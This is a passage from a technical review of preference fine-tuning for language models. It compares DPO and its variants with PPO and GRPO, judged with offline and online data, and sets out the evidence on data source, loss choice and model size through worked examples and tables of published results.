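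Mixing nine answer-writing models without a judge improved the average for three of the four models they tested, though it remained well below the result with judged data. This supports their explanation but doesn't explain Geng and colleagues' success. On OLMo 2 7B, a larger sibling of the model that Curci and colleagues trained, pairs from two Qwen 2.5 models scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the judged data. Those two Qwen models must have had their own habits too. The studies used different answer-writing models, starting models and benchmarks, so the most useful next experiment would train the same starting model on each set of pairs.

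### Human and model judges

Most of these datasets rely on model judges because human labels are expensive. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or less than four cents per prompt. HelpSteer2 needed more than 1,000 human annotators for about 11,000 prompts.

Cheaper AI labels have done at least as well as human labels on benchmarks in two comparisons, though neither isolates the effect of who judged the responses. HelpSteer3 gave better results on Llama than HelpSteer2 but worse results than TuluDPO, although the datasets differ in size and the training settings were not the same. In the 2024 study, replacing human judgements with GPT-4's on AlpacaFarm prompts raised the score by 0.7 points, but the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs.

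Geng and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of judge more cleanly, though without human labellers. They asked GPT-4o to relabel their best pairs, which they had originally labelled by assuming that the larger model's answer was better. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original ones. Changing almost a fifth of the labels made little difference overall, perhaps because most of the disputed pairs were close. It did matter for some abilities, such as truthfulness, which GPT-4o's labels raised by 4.7 points.

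Human and model judges are also likely to make different kinds of mistake. Careless mistakes by many people tend to average out, whereas a single model judge applies similar standards to every pair, including standards that nobody intended. Curci and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour longer answers, certain formatting and text resembling their own. A model trained on a large dataset from one judge can therefore learn the wrong preferences even when the labels are consistent.

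Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. With that much disagreement, a model could produce responses that GPT-4 prefers but people don't, and benchmarks that use a model as judge are poorly suited to detecting this. The evidence supports model labels as a cheap way to raise benchmark scores, but it is less informative about whether users would prefer the resulting models.

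### Data that suits only one model

If a dataset's value depends on the model or the algorithm, it makes little sense to call data the most important component in general. The reversals among the weaker datasets on the eight models support this objection, and so does a result in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. After DPO on the data from OLMo 3's reasoning model, its accuracy fell below that of the SFT model, but the same recipe caused no such problem on a conventional model.

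The best settings for an algorithm can depend on the data too. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs once their answers are far enough apart. A setting that discounted almost no pairs made a model repeat itself after training on narrow-gap data, while discounting more pairs weakened results on wide-gap data. Comparing the two datasets under one setting would therefore partly measure which dataset suited that setting. The same could be true of any comparison with fixed settings, including the one on eight models.

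Defenders of the data-first view can reply that the best datasets have worked well across many models. TuluDPO beat the other four original datasets on every model, including six whose SFT datasets differed from those of the Llama and Qwen models, and UltraMix then beat TuluDPO on all of them. The failure on Instella-MoE also had little to do with the preference data. Its developers had set up two mechanisms to balance work among the model's parts during faster stages of training. After they switched these off, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

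There is less evidence about algorithms, but it supports the same conclusion. In the 2024 study, the five datasets used to compare DPO with PPO ranked in the same order under both, although switching to PPO changed how much each dataset helped. This is enough to justify starting with a dataset that has performed best by a wide margin elsewhere. For datasets within a point of each other, the results on the eight models suggest that a developer would need to retest them on the model in question.

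## The case that training on the model's own outputs matters most

Switching from offline DPO to PPO changes both the loss and the source of the training answers, which come from a fixed dataset in offline DPO and from the current policy in PPO. Some researchers attribute most of the difference in results to this second change. A policy that trains on its own current answers gets feedback on what it is likely to write next. On this view, it matters much less whether PPO, GRPO or a DPO-style loss turns that feedback into updates.

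Researchers can test whether training on the model's own outputs matters most by applying the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just generated. If it does, this should produce most of PPO's advantage.

### What a fixed set of pairs leaves open

Suppose the policy can give only three answers to the user who is panicking about a presentation. The reference model gives the warm answer a probability of 0.45, the brisk answer 0.45, and a rambling anecdote about someone else's presentation 0.10. The preference data contain one judgement for this prompt, that the warm answer is better than the brisk one. The table compares two policies that DPO could reach from this reference model, with $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards of 1.5 for the warm answer, 0.5 for the brisk one and −1.0 for the anecdote.

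| | Warm | Brisk | Anecdote | DPO loss | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.55 | −0.49 | −0.63 |

Both policies make the warm answer twenty times as likely as the brisk one. The reference model gives those two answers equal probability, so the DPO loss depends only on that ratio and is the same for both policies. But Policy B has more than halved the probability of the answer the labeller chose, and it produces the anecdote four times in five.

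Online training would quickly reveal the problem with policy B, because most of its samples would be anecdotes. The reward model would score them at −1.0, and the update would make them less likely. The KL penalty also gives some protection, because online training estimates it on the policy's own samples. Even if the reward model wrongly scored the anecdote at 1.5, the penalty would leave policy A slightly ahead, 1.42 to 1.35.

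Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a more extreme version in which the reference model gives the first two answers 0.5 each and the third zero. If the policy gives the chosen answer probability $a$ and the rejected answer probability $b$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right).$$

Any policy with $b = 0$ and $a > 0$ minimises this loss, including one that gives the chosen answer 0.1 and the third answer 0.9. PPO cannot reach that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO also has solutions PPO rules out.

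That conclusion holds only if the probability is exactly zero. A real language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so for each policy that minimises the DPO loss, some reward model fits the labels equally well and would lead PPO to the same policy. Online training is therefore not guaranteed to be safer. It works in the example because the reward model scores the anecdote correctly, even though nobody labelled the anecdote for this prompt. The reward model presumably learned this from other prompts where labellers rejected similar answers.

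Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which Xu and colleagues credit to the KL penalty.

### Why the chosen answer can lose probability

A language model uses the same parameters to produce the tokens of both answers, so a DPO update that makes the brisk answer less likely can also make the warm answer less likely. The loss keeps improving as long as the brisk answer's probability falls faster. A policy that stored a separate adjustable score for each answer would not end up like policy B, because each update would raise the warm answer's score, lower the brisk answer's and leave the anecdote's unchanged, so the warm answer's probability could only rise.

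*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where preferred answers become less probable during training, and traces the problem to pairs whose two answers are too similar. Training a model to refuse unsafe requests could shift probability from the preferred refusals to answers with the opposite meaning. The paper scores each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Filtering out the highest-scoring pairs prevented this shift.

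DPO doesn't always make the chosen answers less likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, ran DPO on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and saw both chosen and rejected answers become less likely. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They suggest that the larger model had enough capacity to separate the answers, and that UltraFeedback's answers were easier to separate because they came from models of different strength. The two runs differ in both respects, so comparing them can't establish which mattered more. In a toy problem, training raised the likelihood of the chosen answers when the model had few prompts to fit and lowered it when the same model had many, which gives some support to the capacity explanation.

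A fall in the chosen answer's likelihood is not necessarily a failure, because the probability may move to better answers. This must happen when a model trained on two weak answers surpasses both. However, offline DPO includes no check on whether the answers that gain probability are better or worse than the chosen one.

### Experiments that change only the answers

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction by running DPO in rounds. They trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Offline DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before running DPO brought the policy closer to the preference data and raised the rate to 71.8%. They then had this model write new answers, labelled them with a learned reward model, ran DPO and repeated the process. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round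 and 99.7% after two, compared with 99.6% for PPO from the same starting point.

Xu and colleagues also raised offline DPO's safety rate to 95.8% without new answers, by removing the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. DPO in rounds with new answers still fell short of PPO on helpfulness, scoring −2.96 against 4.47. On HH-RLHF, offline DPO scored 0.611, DPO in rounds 0.678 and PPO 0.718 under a reward model not used in training, so new answers closed about three-fifths of the gap between offline DPO and PPO.

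The results on programming fit the view less well. After SFT, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark within five attempts. DPO in rounds lowered this to 34.2%, and PPO raised it to 44.4%. Both methods trained on the policy's own programs and used test cases as a near-perfect judge, although the DPO runs used a correct solution from the dataset whenever the model found none. But PPO's success depended heavily on tuning. Before Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy, PPO scored 18.0%, far below DPO in rounds.

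*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, used the same loss for online and offline training. This loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human labellers and relabelled four public datasets. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those labels. The online policies trained on their own answers, which were judged by a preference model trained on the same labels, so neither group had more information about the labeller's preferences.

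Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that a policy could not win just by moving further from that model. The online policies had higher peak win rates on all four datasets, with the widest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness, even though the researchers searched over settings for the offline runs and used a single fixed configuration for the online ones.

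One possible explanation for the online policy's advantage was that it saw a wider variety of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run step by step. Mild shuffling did no harm, but fully random order gave little improvement over the original offline data, except on the Chat Arena dataset, where it came close to the online result. So on most of the datasets, the benefit of the same answers and judgements depended heavily on when the policy trained on them.

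The offline answers might also have been too poor. Tang and colleagues generated pairs from the final online policy, whose answers were far better, and trained a fresh policy on them offline. The new policy was only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairing answers from the middle and end of the online run, which gave a clearer difference in quality, did not help either. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, because the policy was already likely to write such answers when training began.

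The loss also mattered. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy to imitate only the preferred answer in each pair, training on the shuffled record did about as well as online training. Stale answers therefore seem to do the most harm when the loss lowers their probability, perhaps because the policy has already stopped producing them and lowering it further mainly changes the probabilities of other answers. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed but did not close the gap between online and offline training. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

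Tajwar and colleagues studied when training on fresh answers helps. They varied how many answers the policy wrote before it began to update on them, but kept the number used in each update fixed. When the policy wrote more answers at a time, later updates used staler ones. In one task, the reward was highest for the shortest answers, which the starting model seldom wrote, and the model learned faster and better from fresher answers. In another, the reward was highest for answers of average length, which the starting model already wrote often, and freshness made almost no difference. When the target was far from the starting model, DPO on fresh pairs also beat both offline DPO and PPO, as this view predicts.

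### Refreshing the answers less often

Online and offline training are two ends of a scale. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested points on it by using a copy of the policy to generate answers and refreshing the copy at different intervals. Training is online if the copy is refreshed after every update, and offline if it is never refreshed, because all the answers then come from the starting model. All the runs therefore began with the same kind of data and differed only in how stale it became.

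The starting model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. For chat, the prompts were 1,000 real user requests, and a public reward model picked the best and worst answers to each. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests in the table. The paper's table of chat results has two column headings swapped, so the figures below use the labels from its later table.

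| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
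| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 and 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing online DPO with GRPO, which also trains on fresh answers, lowered those scores by 0.6 and 3.7 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.9. Switching from offline to online training mattered much more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses, even though the two losses are quite different.

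The answers also did not need to come from the latest version of the policy. In mathematics, answers up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones. In chat, refreshing the answers every 100 updates made training too unstable to use, but refreshing them every 10 updates nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, this schedule fell 7 points short with GPT-4o as judge, but less than 1 point short with an older GPT-4 model. Ivison and colleagues likewise saw a small loss when PPO trained on slightly out-of-date answers. Using older answers saves time because many machines can write answers in parallel while the policy trains.

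In these mathematics runs, the likelihood of the chosen answers did not fall much. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a common remedy for falling likelihood, adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer, but it did not help. Fresh pairs may have already removed the problem.

The gap on chat probably overstates the value of fresh answers. Training made up to about 47 passes through the 1,000 prompts (1,500 updates, at 32 per pass). An online run generates new answers on every pass, while an offline run reuses its stored ones, so some of the 23-point gain may come from having more answers. The policy also learned to write longer answers because the reward model favoured length, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when they chose which version of each policy to test. The mathematics runs drew on more than 250,000 problems and had a reliable checker, so their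 smaller gap is better evidence. All the results come from one starting model, and the paper's standard errors for mathematics reflect variation across repeated samples from a trained model, not across repeated training runs.

### Why the two routes should agree

In theory, online training should have no advantage. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. The reason is short. Suppose the reward model can only express rewards that are also the implicit reward of some policy $\pi$, so that $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The best policy for any reward is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, and here

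$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \pi.$$

Fitting a reward model and then optimising it gives the same policy that DPO finds directly. This holds for any number of pairs, including the single pair in the three-answer example.

A more general argument supports the same conclusion. A reward model gets all its information about preferences from the labels and may lose some of it, and the policy's new answers add no human judgements. Online training should therefore do no better than offline training with the same labels. It did do better in the DeepMind experiments, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong.

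Swamy and colleagues think training on the model's own outputs works better because a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than writing one. A reward model may need to pick up only a few features to recognise an answer that calms a nervous speaker, while a policy has to learn which token to write at every step. With limited data, the reward model captures the preferences more accurately than a policy trained on the same preference pairs, even when the two networks are the same size. Online training then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward model.

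To test this, they trained Pythia models to write summaries, using DPO as the optimiser for both online and offline training. They report evidence against several rival explanations, including that online methods merely stay closer to the reference model and that fresh samples merely make optimisation easier. They acknowledge that such factors are hard to rule out completely.

This explanation changes the view's claim, because the benefit would come from a judge that generalises better than the policy, and the policy's own answers would be the means of passing on what the judge has learned. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that their preference models judged pairs from the online runs more accurately than policies of the same size did. However, the preference models read both answers together, which makes the task easier. Accuracy alone also does not explain the gap, since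 policies that were better at telling good answers from bad ones on the original dataset weren't better at writing.

The argument about information applies less to the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues. Their checker and reward model came from outside the training data, so each new answer brought feedback that the offline run never received. Online training in that set-up provides both fresher answers and more information, so its advantage should be larger.

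*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the models cannot represent the truth. It assumes unlimited data, so the results below reflect only the limits of the models. In the table, "RLHF" means training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it.

| What the models can represent | Which method does better |
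|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| The true reward but not the best policy | RLHF does at least as well, and online DPO cannot always catch up |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO does at least as well |
| Neither, with equally limited models | RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both |

Online DPO performs best in only one of these cases. When the policy is the weak part, DPO can settle on the wrong compromise even when trained on fresh answers, because fitting preferences is not the same as maximising reward. This may explain the programming results of Xu and colleagues, in which training on new answers did not fix DPO's poor performance, though nobody has shown that it does.

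With limited data, RLHF can also need far fewer labels than DPO. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reach an error of about $k \log d / n$. With 1,000 features and 10 relevant ones, DPO's error bound is roughly 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

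### Answers that the policy cannot write

A policy can learn from its own answers only if some are better than others. A stronger model could supply a correct solution to a problem the policy always fails, but new samples from the latest version of the policy could not.

Offline training on other models' answers produced large gains in the experiments of Geng and colleagues and in the training of OLMo 3's reasoning model. Useful preference data therefore does not have to come from the model being trained. However, neither comparison included a run with fresh pairs from that model, so the results do not show that the same number of fresh pairs would have done worse.

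Training on answers the model did not write can also fail badly. Xu and colleagues ran offline DPO on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, a dataset of competitive programming problems. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT but none after DPO, when it wrote many meaningless code fragments. The correct programs in the dataset did not help a policy that was unlikely to write anything like them.

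On-policy distillation combines training on the student's own answers with feedback from a stronger teacher. It still can't correct mistakes in outputs the student never generates.

### When the source outweighs the algorithm

Two of the studies ran three methods on the same task: offline DPO, DPO on newer answers, and an online algorithm such as PPO or GRPO. The table uses their published scores to separate the gain from training DPO on newer answers from the further gain from switching to the online algorithm.

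| Task and measure | New answers, still DPO | Then PPO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward | +0.067 | +0.040 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers (%) | +28.1 | −0.3 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −1.3 | +7.4 |
| CodeContests, problems solved (%) | +3.2 | +19.2 |
| Math500 (%) | +5.0 | −0.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (%) | +23.4 | −3.7 |
| Arena-Hard | +12.2 | +3.9 |

New answers made a larger difference than the algorithm on five of the seven measures. The two exceptions, CodeContests and helpfulness on SafeRLHF, both come from Xu and colleagues, who refreshed the answers only once per round of DPO. Their PPO runs sampled new answers for every batch, so the algorithm's effect in the last column also includes some effect from fresher answers and careful tuning. The figures for new answers on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF also include the effect of switching from the dataset's own labels to a reward model's.

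The evidence therefore suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the choice of algorithm when the policy has to move far from its starting point and a reliable judge can assess its new answers. In that case, a developer would probably gain more from collecting new preference pairs from the current policy every few updates than from replacing DPO with PPO. The source matters less when the starting model already writes good answers often, or when training is too short for the data to become outdated. If the policy never produces a good answer to a prompt, new samples give training nothing to reinforce, so the developer first needs better examples or easier prompts.

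## The case that the loss function matters little, and model size and task matter more

Researchers have published more than 20 variants of the DPO loss, usually reporting better results than DPO. Sceptics argue that most of these gains disappear when DPO and its variants are compared using the same model and data. On this view, a developer can use plain DPO and should think harder about which model to train and for what task.

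### What the variants change

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so training always has a reason to widen it. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead sets a target for the gap and squares the distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_c - h_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $h_c$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer and $h_r$ that of the rejected one. In the presentation example, the warm answer had a log-ratio of +2 and the brisk one −3, a gap of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is also 5, so the IPO loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. DPO would keep widening the gap. If the gap reached 8, the IPO loss would be 9 and training would narrow it.

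Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should win. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, point out that a model writes answers using its own probabilities, without a reference model. DPO can therefore rank a pair correctly by log-ratio while the policy gives the rejected answer a higher average probability per token. They found this in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO ranked correctly.

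Averaging over tokens corrects for length. Suppose the warm answer has 60 tokens and a total log-probability of −60, while the brisk one has 30 tokens and −36. The brisk answer has the higher total only because it is shorter. The warm answer has the higher average, at −1.0 against −1.2. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the warm answer's scaled lead of 0.4 is smaller than the margin of 1, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is −0.6 and the loss is 1.04.

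Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, such as a thumbs up from a user, and no second answer to the same prompt. Training raises the log-ratios of good answers above a baseline and lowers those of bad answers below it. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers without a reference model and adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer. This term directly raises the chosen answer's likelihood, which DPO does not guarantee, and lets a developer combine SFT and preference training in one stage. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) connects a range of online and offline methods in a single framework.

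### Twenty losses on one mathematics test

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared many of these losses in about 240 training runs. The runs started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K training problems, so the experiment involved no human preferences. The main test was GSM8K itself.

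In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 variants. DPO averaged 49.8%. No variant beat it by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO.

Li set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.0026 because, with 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO with a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant at the usual threshold but not at Li's. Li's published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points for ORPO's gain.

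A test that can detect only large differences also provides weak evidence of equality when it finds none. Li states that five runs per variant gave an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but DPO's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If a variant's score varied as much, its true advantage would have to be about 8 points for an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold.

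Testing each variant separately would miss a pattern in the ranking. DPOP, which came second at 3.9 points above DPO, also adds a term to keep the chosen answer likely. Such a term could well help in mathematics, where likelihood displacement is more likely because a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by only one digit. A new experiment that tested only this kind of term would need a less severe correction for multiple comparisons.

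SimPO's poor result may reflect its settings more than its loss. Li reports using each variant's published defaults, but ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is the amount by which the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's to meet the margin. At Li's settings the ratio is 5, so the chosen answer must be about 150 times as likely per token as the rejected one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, it need be only 1.6 times as likely. Li's SimPO runs would therefore have kept pushing apart pairs that already met the margin under the recommended settings.

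### How the ranking changed with model size

Li's most surprising result came from repeating the comparison at four model sizes. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Strict matching accepts only answers in the expected format, while flexible matching looks for the final number wherever it appears. The GRPO row shows the version Li calls SGRPO.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible matching |
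|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

Under strict matching, SimPO rises from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B, and SFT falls from the best offline method to the worst. SFT's fall persists under flexible matching, but at 7B DPO leads and SimPO beats only SFT. Much of SimPO's apparent advantage therefore came from putting answers in the right format, as Li acknowledges.

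SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is also small: 2.0 points, or 26 of the 1,319 test questions. It comes from effectively one run of each method, because a software fault gave repeated runs the same data in the same order. Li fixed the fault and repeated runs at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B.

Answer format distorts the 3B results even more. The 3B starting model scores 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching, so it evidently solved many problems without presenting the answer as expected. In Li's original run, DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score by 20 points, to 42.9%, so whether DPO appears to help depends on the matching rule.

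This weakens Li's argument that size itself caused the reversal. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, while the main runs on smaller models updated every parameter. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li tried both methods at 3B and found little difference. But if strict scores at 3B mostly measure format, they are weak evidence about whether LoRA affected the ranking at 7B.

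### From GSM8K to other tasks

Li also tested the 1.5B models on tasks they had not been trained on. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods carries almost no information. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' averages were within 0.5 points of one another.

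Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used in training. The general reasoning results support a narrower conclusion, that training on GSM8K had almost no effect on these abilities, whichever loss it used. No method moved the average more than 0.3 points from the starting model's 59.3%. The losses might still differ if a developer trained the model for general reasoning.

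### Li's order of importance

Li ranks model size as the most important factor, at about 50 points, followed by the training paradigm (SFT or preference training) at about 10, the choice between online and offline training at about 9, and the loss function at about 1.

The figure for size reflects the starting models more than their preference training. Before any of Li's training, the 7B model scored 56 points higher than the 0.5B model, and DPO narrowed the gap to 50. A developer who uses a larger model should expect better results, but this is little help in deciding how to train it. How the gain from training varies with size is more relevant. For DPO, the gain was 14 points at 0.5B, 18 at 1.5B and 8 at 7B.

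The 10-point figure for the training paradigm does not show that the better method changed with model size. SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5B, but DPO beat SFT by 7.4 points at 7B. The two methods also used different data. SFT trained on GSM8K's reference solutions, and DPO trained on pairs of the model's own answers. A 7B model that already solves three-quarters of the problems may have little to learn from imitating the reference solutions.

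At 1.5B, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, but it beat SFT, the best offline method at that size, by only 3.6. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solved enough problems for online training to build on its successes. At 0.5B, GRPO trailed DPO by 1.5 points, and Li did not run online methods at 3B or 7B because they needed more computing power. These results are limited evidence that online training matters more than the loss at every size.

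Li's own scores suggest that 1 point is too low an estimate of the loss function's effect. If we exclude SimPO because of its settings, two of the other three offline preference losses differ by an average of 2.1 points at 1.5B parameters and 2.4 at 7B. The 19 variants differ from DPO by a median of 2.4 points, and chance alone would produce about 1 point of that.

Changing the loss mattered far more in online training. At 1.5B, GRPO, whose loss treats each token separately, reached 58.0%. GSPO, which works with whole answers, reached 39.6%, and CISPO, another variant, reached only 5.2%. Li describes the CISPO runs as pathological failures, and both of the lower figures come from earlier in training, so they don't fairly measure those losses at their best. Still, they show that a loss with unsuitable settings can hurt the score more than any of the choices Li ranks above the loss, apart from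 model size.

Li's evidence therefore supports placing the loss last only among DPO-style losses that work properly, on mathematics problems with one right answer.

### A search of 3,500 runs at one size

Li describes *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) as a study of 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, and criticises it in the related-work section for using a single model size. Spangher and colleagues give the number of algorithms as 16 in one place and 17 in another, and their main results table has 18 rows.

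They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on two tasks based on human preferences, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless replies (HH-RLHF). For each algorithm, they tried three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and, in most cases, two or three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared the best version of each with the SFT model on 200 prompts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over SFT.

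The table compares the methods that appear in both studies. Li's figures are percentages of problems solved, so only the methods' rankings can be compared across all four columns.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B (Li) | GSM8K, 7B (Li) | Summaries, 2B (Spangher and colleagues) | HH-RLHF, 2B (Spangher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.0 | – | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 69 | 51 |
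| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 57 | 59 |

GRPO ranked at or near the top for small models in both studies, but their results differ on whether the DPO-style losses are interchangeable. IPO matched DPO on summaries, but on HH-RLHF it barely improved on SFT, while DPO won 69% of comparisons. With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap between DPO and IPO.

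Several other things could explain part of that gap. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, and do not say whether they did the same for IPO. They estimate that the judge was right only about 70% of the time. They also saw some policies collapse into repeating the same output, which can depend on the settings used for a loss.

Their results still count against a fixed ranking of losses, because IPO's rank changed with the task while model size stayed the same. PPO won only 58% and 59% of its comparisons, well behind DPO, whereas Ivison and colleagues had found a small advantage for PPO. Lambert notes that many policy-gradient methods can be tuned to fit a specific task.

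Li repeated runs and varied the model's size but mostly kept default settings, while Spangher and colleagues tuned each algorithm but tested only one model size.

### The reply from designers of new losses

Designers of new losses can object that GSM8K is the wrong test, since they built many of these losses to improve chat. Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on chat benchmarks after tuning every competing loss. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two set-ups. In the "base" set-up, they did the SFT themselves and trained on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. In the "instruct" set-up, they took the developer's finished chat model and built new pairs from its answers.

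SimPO beat DPO in all four cases, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. It also cut training time by about 20% relative to a standard DPO implementation because it needs no reference model. At least one detail of the loss made a large difference. Removing the averaging over tokens lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score on the Mistral base model from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%.

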